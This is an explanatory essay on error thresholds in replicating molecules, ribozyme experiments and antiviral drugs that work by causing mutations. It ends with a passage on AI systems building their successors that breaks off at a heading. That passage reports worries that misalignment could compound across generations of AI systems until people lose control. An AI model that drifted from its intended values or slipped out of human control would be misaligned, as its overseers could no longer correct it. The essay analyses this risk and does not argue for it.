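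Information can also be lost without copying errors. If strands grow a little at a time, separating and pairing with a new partner after each step, a strand can continue with the wrong sequence when the same short run of letters occurs in two places. Higgs calls this scrambling. In his group's simulations, repeating patterns of 12 to 20 letters were stable, but a 44-letter pattern encoding a small ribozyme barely survived under the most favourable assumptions.

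### The hypercycle

Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed dividing the information among several strands, each short enough to keep its share despite copying errors. Separate strands would normally compete until only the fastest-copying one was left, so Eigen and Schuster linked them in a hypercycle. Each strand helps to copy the next, and the last helps to copy the first, so each depends on all the others.

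The cycle can be broken by a mutant that is copied with a member's help but helps no other member. Suppose member i grows at the rate kᵢxᵢ₋₁, where xᵢ₋₁ is the concentration of its helper, and a mutant copied by the same helper grows at the rate kₚxᵢ₋₁. The outflow removes both equally, so the logarithm of the ratio of mutants to members changes at the rate (kₚ − kᵢ)xᵢ₋₁. If the helper copies the mutant even slightly faster, the mutant displaces the member and breaks the cycle. *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) reports the theory's claim that such parasites are harmless because the cycle grows faster than exponentially, but this can be true only of parasites that get less help than the member they compete with. A parasite is likely to get more, because it can lose the letters that made it useful and become shorter and quicker to copy. *Primitive Compartmentalization for the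 Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules* calls this "survival of the shortest" and says it was first observed in the laboratory more than 50 years ago.

Even without parasites, the hypercycle gains less than it seems to. Obermayer and Frey (2009), in *Escalation of error catastrophe for enzymatic self-replicators*, studied ribozymes that copy only strands of their own kind. More errors leave fewer working ribozymes, copying slows down, and the number of working ribozymes falls further. A simplified version of their model shows the size of the effect. Let masters reproduce at the rate γx, where x is their share of the population, and all other sequences at rate 1. At equilibrium

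γx² − (γQ + 1)x + 1 = 0,

which has a solution only if Q ≥ (2√γ − 1)/γ. For γ = 100 and an error rate of 1%, this allows 165 sites, whereas a master with a constant hundredfold advantage could have 458. The loss is also more abrupt than in Eigen's model, because the master still makes up 10% of the population at the limit and disappears altogether beyond it.

In a hypercycle of n equal members, γ/n replaces γ. Two members could then have 133 sites each, or 266 in total, far fewer than the 458 sites of a single strand with a constant advantage. With more than four members, the concentrations swing so widely that chance can eliminate a member, and the remaining strands then compete with one another. In 2016, Szostak and colleagues knew of no experimental hypercycle, although a 2012 experiment had produced a cooperating network of ribozyme fragments.

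### Molecules in compartments

Parasites are a problem for any ribozyme that copies other strands, with or without a hypercycle. In a well-stirred mixture, such a ribozyme copies working and broken strands alike, so the working ones have no advantage (σ = 1). Any error rate above zero then destroys the information, as in the chain of copies without selection.

Keeping related strands together restores the advantage. Higgs describes a simulation on a square grid in which ribozymes copy only their neighbours. Working strands form clusters, and parasites with no ribozyme nearby are not copied. The ribozymes survived if no more than about 14% of copies had a disabling mistake. At an error rate of 1% per site, that would allow only 15 sites where a mistake is disabling, though the figure depends on the simulation's copying and decay rates.

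Replicators survive more easily in protocells, which are small membrane-bound droplets, than on surfaces. In the stochastic corrector model of Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter, strands multiply inside a protocell, which then divides and distributes them at random between its two daughters. Daughters that happen to get fewer parasites grow faster and leave more descendants. In *Survival of RNA Replicators Is Much Easier in Protocells*, Shah, de Bouter and colleagues (2019) found that ribozymes in protocells could survive with slower copying and higher error rates than those on a surface. Laboratory support came in 2016, when Matsumura and colleagues tested temporary compartments with real replicating molecules, according to *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*.

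The random division that removes parasites can also remove necessary genes. If a protocell has five copies of each gene, a daughter inherits at least one copy of every gene with probability (31/32)^k, where k is the number of different genes. This is 85% for five genes and 4% for 100. *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* describes such a protocell with more than a handful of different genes as hard to imagine. Joining the genes into one strand would keep them together, but the error threshold would again limit the length of that strand.

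### Mutations that leave the function intact

The limit may also be less strict than Eigen's formula suggests. A ribozyme works because it folds into a certain shape, and many different sequences fold into the same shape. Kun and colleagues estimated how much this relaxes the limit for two natural ribozymes, the Neurospora VS ribozyme with 144 letters and the hairpin ribozyme with 50. They collected laboratory measurements of 183 mutants of the VS ribozyme and 142 of the hairpin ribozyme, and derived rules for estimating the activity of any sequence of the same length from its folding, its mispaired letters and the letters at critical sites.

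They then simulated populations of 10,000 strands at various error rates, recorded how long the function lasted, and extrapolated to an infinite population. They estimated a threshold error rate of 5.3% for the VS ribozyme and 14.4% for the hairpin. A single-peak landscape with the average activity of the tested single mutants gave thresholds of 1.4% and 4.2%, respectively.

To extend the result to longer genomes, they used a formula from *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* (Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg, 2005). It is essentially the earlier limit for redundant genomes, which counts only harmful changes as errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the maximum length is 7,000 to 8,000 letters, enough for more than 100 genes of 70 letters each. At 3%, the error rate of an RNA-copying ribozyme from 2001, the maximum is about 250 letters. That is long enough for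 the ribozyme itself, but it could add no more than 14 letters to a strand.

Harmless mutations account for little of this increase. They make up 26% of single changes in the VS ribozyme and 22% in the hairpin, which raises the maximum genome length by a factor of only 1.3 or 1.4. The selective advantage matters more, and Kun and colleagues inferred it from their simulated thresholds as 318 for the VS ribozyme and 386 for the hairpin. At an error rate of 0.1%, the VS figures give a limit of about 7,800 letters, but with a tenfold advantage and the same harmless mutations, the limit would be 3,100. An advantage of 318 assumes that a strand's reproduction depends closely on its own activity as an enzyme. This assumption fails if other ribozymes copy the strand whether or not it works. Kun and colleagues call applying the formula to the 2001 ribozyme "an admitted leap".

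Szilágyi and colleagues later applied the same approach to 305 known ribozymes and aptamers (RNA strands that bind a particular molecule). All of them could survive copying with 99% accuracy, and most could survive 96.5%. The researchers assumed the same high selective advantage and counted a mutation as harmless if it left the predicted folding unchanged, although some such mutations destroy the strand's function. They also stress that each strand is only a single gene, not a whole genome.

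### Lethal mutants and truncated selection

Saakian, Biebricher and Hu (2011), in *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox*, think that harmless mutations help even less. In an example where the simple formula allows 1,000 letters, making 27% of the master's immediate neighbours as fit as the master raises the limit only to 1,016. The disagreement is over whether harmless mutations can accumulate. If a strand with one harmless mutation can usually tolerate another, the tolerant sites drop out of the calculation and the limit rises to about 1,370. Saakian and colleagues accept this for sites where mutations have no effect at all, but they argue that supposedly neutral mutations in real RNA usually reduce fitness slightly, and that these reductions add up.

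Szilágyi and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for every possible sequence of up to 16 letters in a two-letter alphabet. Sequences that folded into the same shape survived higher error rates than equally large sets of randomly chosen sequences, and the number of harmless neighbours predicted the threshold well. This supports the view that harmless mistakes accumulate, at least in short strands where only the shape matters.

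Saakian and colleagues propose a combination of two other effects. The first is that many single mutations are lethal, so the mutants don't compete with the master. If 40% are lethal, the limit rises from 1,000 letters to 1,666, and if 80% are lethal, it rises to 5,000. But exact copies of such long strands become so rare that only an enormous population would contain any. The second effect, truncated selection, reduces this problem because strands with more than a certain number of mistakes cannot reproduce, so the survivors stay close to the master. With 80% lethal mutations and at most three tolerated mistakes, the limit is 7,450 letters, about the genome size that Kun and colleagues consider sufficient for a simple RNA organism.

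The starting value of 1,000 letters is generous, because with a tenfold advantage it requires an error rate of 0.23%, well below the estimates for copying without enzymes. The proposal also requires each strand to be copied many times to produce an exact copy. At 7,450 letters, the fraction of exact copies is σ^(−7.45), or one in 1,700 if the master's advantage is 2.7 and one in 28 million if it is tenfold. Strands don't go extinct in the model because they survive being copied and can be copied again without limit, but real RNA decays. Saakian and colleagues acknowledge that protocells could not survive this way, because a cell ceases to exist when it divides and the line would end if too many daughters died.

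A broken ribozyme may also still serve as a template. If other ribozymes copy it, it is a parasite, and the supposedly lethal mutation was not lethal. Protocells would make such mutations harmful again, but the proposal does not work for protocells.

### An experiment with two copying enzymes

Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, tested the threshold directly in the laboratory. They used two RNA polymerases, ribozymes that build a new strand along a template: the older 52-2 and the newer, more accurate 71-89. Each copied the hammerhead, a ribozyme of about 34 letters that cuts RNA, over eight rounds.

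In each round, the polymerase made complementary strands from the hammerheads, then new hammerheads from the complements. The experimenters attached the new hammerheads to magnetic beads by a piece of RNA that a working hammerhead can cut. Protein enzymes multiplied those that cut themselves loose, and these went on to the next round. A check on the protein steps found no significant preference for particular sequences.

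| | Polymerase 52-2 | Polymerase 71-89 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per letter, complement only | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Accuracy per letter, full cycle | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| Mistakes per strand | more than 10 in most by round 6 | fewer than 5 on average in round 8 |
| Difference between two random strands, round 8 | about 50% | about 20% |
| Cutting activity, round 8 | barely detectable | maintained |

The 52-2 lineage lost its function, while the 71-89 lineage kept it. In the simple model, the advantage a working hammerhead needs over its mutants depends on how many of the 27 copied letters matter. If all of them do, it needs a 260-fold advantage with 52-2 and a 23-fold advantage with 71-89. If only the ten letters that tolerate no change matter, it needs 8-fold and 3-fold advantages. The actual advantage was limited because some inactive strands broke spontaneously and came off the beads.

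The result agrees with the theory, but the theory could not have predicted it precisely. Papastavrou and colleagues cite work on other RNA-cutting ribozymes which suggests that the tolerable error rate can be at least seven times the simple estimate of one mistake per strand. Seven times the estimate would be 26% per letter here, yet 52-2 failed at 18.6%. The comparison between the two polymerases also rests on one lineage each, and they worked at different magnesium concentrations.

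The successful lineage kept its function but not its original sequence. The starting hammerhead declined from the first round, and variants with two to six mutations replaced it. The five most prominent variants were 1.5 to 3 times less active at cutting RNA than the original, but the polymerase copied them so much more readily that their overall fitness was three to eight times as high.

The better polymerase, 71-89, came from 18 rounds of selection in which each candidate had to build another ribozyme, the class I ligase, which has 33 highly conserved letters and 41 partly conserved ones. Candidates that made too many mistakes produced inactive ligases and were eliminated. This selected for accuracy, but no polymerase had to copy itself, because protein enzymes copied the polymerases between rounds. Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that 71-89, which has 182 letters, would need an accuracy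 of 97 to 98% to sustain its own evolution.

### A much shorter enzyme

In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) looked for a shorter polymerase instead of making a long one more accurate. They searched trillions of random sequences and, after 18 rounds of selection, obtained QT45, which has only 45 letters. It works in ice and adds letters in blocks of three. In *Ribozyme-catalysed RNA synthesis using triplet building blocks*, Attwater, Raguram and colleagues (2018) described an earlier ribozyme that also used triplets. It could make its own catalytic part only in five separate segments.

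QT45 made its complementary strand from a mixture of all 64 possible triplets with an accuracy of 94.1% per letter. It copied a hammerhead with 92.6% accuracy. If errors had been independent, about 6.5% of the complementary strands would have been perfect. In fact 10.9% were, which suggests that errors cluster, as one might expect when QT45 adds letters three at a time. QT45 also made a copy of itself from its complement, but needed a selected set of triplets and one ready-made piece of six letters.

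These reactions happened separately, and each yielded about 0.2% after 72 days. Half of the QT45 in a standard reaction breaks down in about 117 days, so the enzyme decays much faster than it replaces itself. The conditions were based on 2025 work in which the same laboratory used cycles of freezing, thawing and changing acidity to keep another polymerase copying RNA exponentially. Under such cycles, QT45 copied both strands of a test RNA in one vessel, but it has not yet done this with its own two strands.

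A shorter strand needs a much smaller advantage to survive. If every letter matters, a 182-letter strand copied at the single-copy accuracy of 71-89 needs an advantage of about 35 million, while QT45 at 94.1% needs about 15. But a short enzyme can tolerate few changes. Gianni and colleagues measured the effects of all single mutations and nearly all double mutations in QT45, and most were harmful. When they put these measurements into a quasispecies model, active strands made up less than 0.5% of the population at QT45's present accuracy. At 97.4%, which the 2018 ribozyme had reached on other templates, the share rose to about 12%.

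Higgs regards QT45 as evidence that ribozymes can replicate themselves, and notes that its length is close to what his simulations allow for copying without enzymes. *Brave new RNA world(s)*, another 2026 review, emphasises that polymerases can be much smaller than researchers had assumed. QT45's short length narrows the paradox, but its accuracy is still too low, because with a tenfold advantage, error rates of 5.9% and 7.4% allow only about 38 and 30 letters. It is also not clearly more accurate than copying without enzymes, which has estimated accuracies of 90 to 99%.

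### How a copying system can raise its own limit

An enzyme that improves copying has to survive at the accuracy that exists before it does its work. If ℓ(v) is the length of the shortest enzyme that can lower the error rate from u to v, a population can take this step only if

ℓ(v) < ln σ / u.

In the earlier example with a limit of 229 sites, an enzyme of 200 sites that halves the error rate would fit within the limit. Once established, it would roughly double the limit, allowing a longer, more accurate enzyme to replace it. A series of small improvements can therefore reach a length that would be impossible in one step. The enzyme must also mainly benefit strands that carry its sequence, so parasites and compartments matter even when the enzyme is short enough.

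If the shortest enzyme that halves the error rate has 300 sites, the population cannot acquire it gradually, although the enzyme could maintain itself once there were enough copies. Outside help can make such a step possible. The laboratory polymerases became more accurate even though they were far too long to maintain themselves, because protein enzymes copied them. The first replicators had no such help, so each improvement had to be small enough to maintain with the copying accuracy they already had.

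## RNA viruses and drugs that raise their error rate

Many viruses, including those that cause polio, influenza and COVID-19, have genomes made of RNA. A protein enzyme copies these genomes far more accurately than any known ribozyme, but in most of these viruses nothing corrects its mistakes. Their genomes usually have between 4,000 and 16,000 letters. Estimated error rates range from one wrong letter in a million to one in 10,000 per round of infection.

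Poliovirus has 7,440 letters and an estimated error rate of 0.00009 per letter, so a new genome carries on average 7,440 × 0.00009 = 0.67 new mistakes. Influenza A has 13,600 letters and an error rate of 0.000023, which gives 0.31. If errors are independent, about 51% of new poliovirus genomes and 73% of new influenza genomes are exact copies. These figures are rough. Published measurements for poliovirus differ by a factor of 14, so its average could be from 0.16 to 2.2. Even so, bacteria and DNA viruses make far fewer mistakes, only about 0.003 per genome copied.

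A figure close to one mistake per genome looked significant because it is near Eigen's threshold for a master with a modest advantage. In early experiments, according to virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, mutagens (substances that cause mutations) drastically cut the output of poliovirus and vesicular stomatitis virus while raising the number of mutations only two- or threefold. Many virologists concluded that RNA viruses are close to error catastrophe, where variety helps them adapt but a few more mistakes would ruin them. The number of mistakes per genome is not enough to show this, because the threshold also depends on σ and on how many mutations are lethal.

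### Poliovirus and ribavirin

Ribavirin, an antiviral drug discovered in 1972, resembles one of the building blocks of RNA. The poliovirus polymerase builds it into new strands in place of the letter G or A. When such a strand is copied, ribavirin pairs equally well with C and U, so the next copy often gets the wrong letter. In cell culture, ribavirin cut production of infectious poliovirus to as little as 0.00001% of normal, according to *The broad spectrum antiviral ribonucleoside ribavirin*, and its antiviral effect rose with the number of mutations.

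That correlation did not show whether the mutations caused the damage. In 2001 Shane Crotty, Craig Cameron and Raul Andino therefore tested the genomes separately from the drug. They extracted viral RNA from treated cells, put it into fresh cells and measured how many infections a given amount of RNA caused.

| Ribavirin dose | Mutations per 10,000 letters | Mutations per genome | Infectivity of the RNA |
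|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 400 µM | 9.3 | 6.9 | 5% |
| 1,000 µM | 20.8 | 15.5 | 0.7% |

If a fraction p of the additional mutations is lethal and they occur independently, infectivity should drop to e^(−pm), where m is the number of additional mutations per genome. To explain these losses, p would have to be 0.35 at the highest dose, which added 14 mutations, and 0.55 at the middle dose, which added 5.4. When researchers introduce single random mutations into viruses, 20 to 40% are lethal, so lethal mutations could account for the loss at the highest dose and for much of it at the middle one. Harmful but nonlethal mutations could explain some of the rest.

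The lowest dose fits less well. At 100 µM the average rose only from 1.5 to 1.9 mutations per genome, and virology.ws puts infectivity at about 30% when genomes carry two mutations. Even if every added mutation were lethal, an average of half an extra mutation per genome could not reduce infectivity below 61%. Either the mutation counts are imprecise or ribavirin also harms the RNA in another way.

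Poliovirus can become resistant to ribavirin by copying more accurately. Researchers grew the virus in increasing concentrations of the drug and obtained a variant whose polymerase has a single changed amino acid and makes fewer errors even without ribavirin. This variant was less fit and less virulent in mice, according to *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*. Virologists at first took this as evidence that the virus needs genetic variety. Researchers later traced much of the weakness to slower copying, which suggests that poliovirus may make many mistakes because it benefits more from fast copying than from accurate copying.

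### The condition for extinction

The ribavirin experiments concern the death of a virus, so they need a different calculation from Eigen's, which holds the population constant. Let R be the number of new cells that one infected cell would go on to infect if every copy were free of mutations. Let U be the average number of lethal mutations per copy. If the mutations are independent, a copy has none with probability e^(−U). Each infected cell therefore leads to R·e^(−U) others, and the population dies out when

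R·e^(−U) < 1, or U > ln R.

A virus with R = 10 can tolerate an average of 2.3 lethal mutations per copy, and one with R = 100 can tolerate 4.6. Just beyond the limit, extinction is slow. With R = 10 and U = 2.5, the number of infected cells falls by 18% per round, so a billion infected cells would take about 105 rounds to disappear. With U = 4 it would take about 12.

Nonlethal mutations can also have this effect. If each harmful mutation lowers reproduction by a small fraction s, selection removes the mutations slowly, and they build up until the average genome carries U/s of them, where U now counts all harmful mutations. Average reproduction ends up at e^(−U) of its original value whatever s is. Matuszewski, Ormond and colleagues give the same condition, U > ln R, in *Two sides of the same coin*. A smaller s only delays the outcome, but the delay matters in an infection that lasts a week,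 because mutations that each lower reproduction by 1% take hundreds of rounds to reach their full number.

R depends on both the virus and its surroundings. Bull, Rafael Sanjuán and Wilke developed a general theory in *Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses* (2007) and compared the condition to the threshold for eradicating an epidemic. An immune response or a second drug that reduces R from 10 to 2 lowers the tolerable U from 2.3 to 0.7, so the same dose of the same mutagen could clear an infection in one patient and fail in another.

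### Why extinction is not error catastrophe

Virologists long described the effect of ribavirin as error catastrophe. Bull and colleagues call lethal mutagenesis, the destruction of a virus by added mutations, an "extinction catastrophe" to keep the two apart. In an error catastrophe, one self-sustaining type displaces another, whereas in an extinction no type can sustain itself. Eigen's master disappears when σ·e^(−uL) < 1, where σ compares the master with its mutants. The condition for extinction looks similar, but it replaces σ with R, an absolute number of new infections. In the simplest case Bull and colleagues consider, a virus has only one viable genotype. It can go extinct but cannot suffer an error catastrophe, because no other type can replace it.

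As the mutation rate rises, either the error catastrophe or extinction can come first. Suppose that a cell infected by the master leads to 10 new infections and a cell infected by any viable mutant leads to 5, and that further non-lethal mutations have no effect on the mutants. If half of all mutations are lethal, the mutants displace the master at an average of 1.4 mutations per copy, and the population survives until the average reaches 3.2. Without the mutants it would have died out at 2.3, so here the error catastrophe postpones extinction. If 80% of mutations are lethal, the mutants would not displace the master until the average reached 3.5, but the whole population dies out at 2.3, with the master still in it.

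The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A fall in infectivity, like the one Crotty, Cameron and Andino measured, shows that many genomes are defective. Demonstrating an error catastrophe would require showing that a fitter type had lost its place to a less fit but more error-tolerant one. In 2005, Bull and colleagues knew of no experiment that had done this, and they suggested RNA molecules in the laboratory as the most promising system. The closest test so far is the 2024 experiment in which the hammerhead lost its function when copied by the less accurate polymerase.

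### Favipiravir and molnupiravir

Two newer drugs, favipiravir and KP-1461, also work as false building blocks. In *Lethal mutagenesis of an RNA plant virus via lethal defection*, Díaz-Martínez, Brichette-Mieg and colleagues (2018) recount that favipiravir increased the number of mutations in norovirus in mice, reduced the amount of virus and in some cases eliminated it. However, they also describe a trial in people with HIV in which KP-1461 altered the pattern of mutations without lowering the amount of virus.

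Molnupiravir provides much more human data, because doctors have prescribed it widely for COVID-19. It mainly causes transitions, which swap chemically similar letters (G with A, or C with U). All other substitutions are transversions, so a rise in the ratio of transitions to transversions is a sign that the drug is acting on the virus. In the AGILE trial, researchers sequenced virus from 59 patients who took molnupiravir and 65 who took a placebo. *Characterisation of SARS-CoV-2 genomic variation in response to molnupiravir treatment* reports that the ratio rose significantly in the treated group, but that no particular mutation was associated with treatment. The larger PANORAMIC trial yielded 1,436 usable genome sequences, and *Randomized controlled trial of molnupiravir SARS-CoV-2 viral and antibody response* reports a higher ratio and more diverse viruses in treated patients than in those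 who received usual care.

Some of the mutated viruses survived. Sanderson, Hisner and colleagues (2023), in *A molnupiravir-associated mutational signature in global SARS-CoV-2 genomes*, searched the virus's global family tree for branches with unusually many mutations and a high proportion of changes from G to A. Almost all of these branches appeared from 2022, after molnupiravir came into use, and in the countries and age groups that used it most. The pattern of mutations matched that in patients known to have taken the drug. In some cases, related viruses were found in several people, which means a heavily mutated virus had been passed on.

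Survivors of this kind are consistent with the extinction condition. Molnupiravir is usually taken for only five days, which may be too short to eliminate the virus from a patient with many infected cells, even if R·e^(−U) is below 1. Once treatment stops, U returns to its natural level and any remaining viable virus can grow again. Trials recorded such rebounds. In simulations from *Molnupiravir clinical trial simulation suggests that polymerase chain reaction underestimates antiviral potency*, longer treatment prevented rebounds better than higher doses did. The standard PCR test may also make the drug look weaker than it is, because it counts viral RNA whether or not that RNA can still infect a cell.

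The risk in raising the error rate without eliminating the virus is hard to judge. Bull and colleagues point out that a permanently higher rate could keep a virus unfit, because it lowers average reproduction and makes narrow fitness peaks unreachable. The higher rate could also speed up adaptation. Which effect is stronger depends on the fitness landscape, and too little is known about that landscape.

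### The dispute over the mechanism

Researchers agree that these drugs cause mutations but disagree about whether the mutations are what stops the virus. Ribavirin also blocks an enzyme that infected cells need to make the letter G, and it affects the immune system. In one experiment with influenza, the shortage of G levelled off at a dose of 25 µM, while most of the antiviral effect appeared at higher doses, so the shortage alone could not explain the effect. But *Hydrogen Bonding (Base Pairing) in Antiviral Activity* cites repeated findings that ribavirin may not work through copying errors against yellow fever virus and its relatives. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity*, a 2022 review, still calls ribavirin's mechanism "largely elusive".

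Díaz-Martínez and colleagues favour an explanation called lethal defection, in which a moderate number of mutations produces "defectors", genomes that can still be copied but cannot infect new cells. Defectors make faulty proteins, which intact genomes in the same cell also have to use, so the infection can collapse even though many genomes are undamaged. The researchers tested the idea by giving the mutagen 5-fluorouracil to tobacco plants infected with tobacco mosaic virus. After ten days at the highest dose, the virus was less infectious, but the plants contained as much viral RNA as before. The average number of mutations had not increased, although the kinds of mutation had changed as expected from the drug. Infectivity recovered after treatment ended.

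Defectors would be expected to leave the amount of RNA unchanged, but so would lethal mutations that block infection and permit copying without interfering with other genomes. The sequenced stretches covered only 1,320 of the virus's roughly 6,400 letters, and the comparison at ten days used 32 mutations. If defectors do interfere, a virus could die out at a lower error rate than U = ln R.

Bull and others at the University of Texas knew T7, a DNA virus that infects bacteria, well enough to predict precisely how a mutagen should weaken it. Instead, after 200 generations in the mutagen, the virus was replicating 90% faster than its ancestors, The New York Times (2010) reported. The theory leaves out beneficial mutations, which a mutagen also makes more common. Matuszewski and colleagues conclude that test results have largely failed to match even the qualitative predictions of the genetic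 models, probably because the models ignore adaptation, interactions between mutations and differences in their effects.

Viruses might also escape by evolving genomes that tolerate more mutations. In *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?*, O'Dea, Keller and Wilke (2010) examined this with models that included RNA folding. They found that mutagens can favour such genomes, but that this tolerance is unlikely to raise the extinction threshold much.

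*Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses* predicts that sequencing cannot distinguish a fatal mutation rate from a tolerable one, because genomes in a large population change in the same way whether the number of viruses is falling or stable. A proper test has to measure both U and R, and R is difficult to measure inside a body. Estimates of the limit come mostly from models. In *Lethal mutagenesis viruses and bacteria*, simulated RNA viruses died out at close to seven mutations of all kinds per genome copied. If a third of these were lethal and the rest harmless, that would correspond to R = 10. By this estimate poliovirus, which averages 0.67 mutations, is not especially close to the limit.

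The condition U > ln R also assumes a large population. Wylie and Shakhnovich calculated in *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations* (2012) that small populations can die out much sooner because chance weakens selection. Matuszewski and colleagues therefore treat lethal mutagenesis as the large-population case of mutational meltdown. Viral populations are often effectively smaller than their particle counts, since only a few particles may found the next generation.

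### How coronaviruses keep long genomes

Coronavirus genomes have about 30,000 letters, four times as many as poliovirus. At poliovirus's error rate they would gain 2.7 mistakes per copy, and a master sequence with a tenfold advantage could keep only about 25,600 letters. The mouse hepatitis virus, a coronavirus of 31,400 letters, has an estimated error rate of 0.0000035 per letter, or 0.11 mistakes per genome.

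The difference is due to proofreading. When the polymerase adds a wrong letter, the end of the new strand fits its template badly and copying stalls. An enzyme called ExoN can then cut off the wrong letter so that the polymerase can try again. ExoN is part of a protein whose gene is about 1,600 letters long, or 5% of the genome. The gene therefore fits easily within the length that the polymerase could maintain without ExoN, which is the condition for a copying system to raise its own limit.

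Researchers have disabled ExoN in mouse hepatitis virus and in the 2003 SARS virus by changing a few letters of its gene. The error rate rose about 15- to 20-fold, and both viruses still grew, but less well. They were also more sensitive to the mutagen 5-fluorouracil. After treatment with it, SARS virus without working ExoN accumulated 16 times as many mutations as the normal virus, and 90% of them were of the kinds 5-fluorouracil causes. ExoN's proofreading therefore protects coronaviruses from some mutagens, but molnupiravir works against them because ExoN often fails to remove it.

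A 15-fold increase would take mouse hepatitis virus from 0.11 to about 1.7 mistakes per genome, which is still below the 2.3 lethal mutations that a virus with R = 10 could tolerate. Consistent with this, the virus survived with ExoN disabled when Mark Denison's laboratory at Vanderbilt University transferred it from one cell culture to the next 250 times. It did not restore ExoN, and it grew better at the end than at the beginning. Attempts to disable ExoN in the viruses that cause MERS and COVID-19 produced no viable virus. Since their relatives can tolerate the additional errors, ExoN probably has some other function that these viruses need.

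### Repair in cells

Cells have far longer genomes and combine several layers of correction. A DNA polymerase inserts a wrong letter roughly once in 100,000 times, and its proofreading removes about 99% of these mistakes. Mismatch repair then checks the finished double strand and removes most of the rest, bringing the error rate to between one in a billion and one in ten billion. Because each layer removes a share of the errors left by the one before, adding one moderately reliable check can make copying a hundred times more accurate.

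Where the two strands of DNA disagree, mismatch repair uses the old strand as a reference to correct the new one. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, repair enzymes can distinguish the strands because old ones carry chemical tags that new ones lack for a short time after copying. Once the new strand is tagged, the enzymes can no longer distinguish a mistake that escaped repair from the original letter. After the next round of copying, both strands contain the mistake, so there is no correct strand to compare it with.

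### Drake's rule and the drift barrier

In 1991 the geneticist John Drake noticed that microbes with DNA genomes all make about 0.003 mistakes per genome copy, from a virus with 6,400 letters to yeast with 12 million. Drake's rule, as this is called, means that the error rate per letter is inversely proportional to the length of the genome. More recent sequencing gives a somewhat lower figure for *E. coli*, about 0.001 per copy.

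Eigen's threshold also makes the highest tolerable error rate per base inversely proportional to genome length, but it does not explain why microbes make as few as 0.003 mistakes per genome. A microbe with that error rate would be at the threshold only if its master sequence had a 0.3% advantage over its mutants. With a tenfold advantage, it could make several hundred times as many mistakes, so something other than the danger of losing the master sequence must have made cells so accurate.

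Selection can favour accuracy long before that danger arises, because more accurate parents have fewer damaged offspring. Let H be the average number of harmful mutations per genome per generation. A variant that makes a fraction f fewer mistakes eventually gains a reproductive advantage of about fH if its genes stay together. In a population of size N, chance overrides any advantage much smaller than 1/N, so selection can establish the variant only if

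fH > 1/N, approximately.

Each improvement lowers H, which makes the next one less valuable. In a population of 10,000, selection can favour a 10% improvement until H falls to about 0.001, after which the benefit is too small to matter. Mutations that damage the copying machinery are also more common than mutations that improve it, and slightly damaging ones can spread by chance. Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist, calls this limit the drift barrier. It implies that selection stops improving accuracy well before copying becomes perfect, even where chemistry would allow better enzymes, and that it stops at a lower accuracy in smaller populations.

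Here N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would be as strong as in the real one. It is around 100 million for *E. coli* and 10,000 to 20,000 for humans. Humans also have about 60 times as many mutations per letter per generation, as expected from the drift barrier. But a human generation includes many cell divisions, and per division human copying is about as accurate as that of *E. coli*. Lynch's explanation is that selection acts on the total number of mutations per generation, so species with more divisions per generation need more accurate copying to keep that total down.

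The formula fits bacteria less well. If one *E. coli* copy in 10,000 has a harmful mutation, selection should still favor an improvement of only 0.01% in a population of 100 million. Either the remaining improvements are smaller than that, or greater accuracy has a disadvantage. Proofreading takes time and energy, and the more accurate poliovirus copied itself more slowly.

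## A chain of AI systems that each build the next

A genome reaches the next generation through chemistry, but an AI system that built another would pass on its values less directly. It would write the training code, choose or produce the training data and judge the results, and the new system, its successor, would acquire its own goals and limits from that training. A successor is faithful if it has kept all the values that people wanted its builder to pass on. Each step might lose a little, and over a long chain the losses could add up as they do in a line of copied strands.

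AI systems already do part of this work. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. People were still better at deciding which problems mattered and which results to trust.

### The calculation behind the worry

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. One of his concerns is what he calls compounding error in alignment techniques, the methods of giving an AI system the values its developers intend. A technique that is 99.9% accurate, he writes, is 95.12% accurate after 50 generations and 60.5% accurate after 500. He thinks things can go wrong quickly unless the technique is perfectly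 accurate and there are theoretical reasons to expect it to stay accurate in smarter systems.

0.999^50 is about 0.95 and 0.999^500 is about 0.61, but what these results mean depends on what the 99.9% measures. If it is the chance that a successor inherits everything, a line of systems has a 95% chance of still being faithful after 50 generations. If it is the proportion of values that survive each step, 95% of the values remain on average after 50 generations, but the line has almost certainly lost some of them. With 1,000 separate values, the chance that all remain is about one in 5 × 10^21.

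Lo and Zhao (2026) assume in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that one cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year. At that pace, 50 generations would take 12 to 50 years and 500 would take more than a century, though AI systems that speed up their own development could shorten the cycle.

Anthropic's essay, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro, describes a worse possibility. Today's rare cases of misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Clark's calculation assumes a constant failure rate. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% and grows by 5% with each generation, the chance that a line is still faithful falls to 81% after 50 generations and 7% after 100. At a constant 0.1%, the chances are 95% and 90%.

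The essay also considers the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models discover better methods than people have found. If the failure rate starts at 0.1% and falls by 5% with each generation, the chance of staying faithful never drops below 98%, even in an endless chain. So a chain can last without perfect accuracy or any selection if each system is sufficiently better at building than the one before. Favaro and Clark warn that people may not be able to tell which course they are on.

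### How much a successor has to inherit

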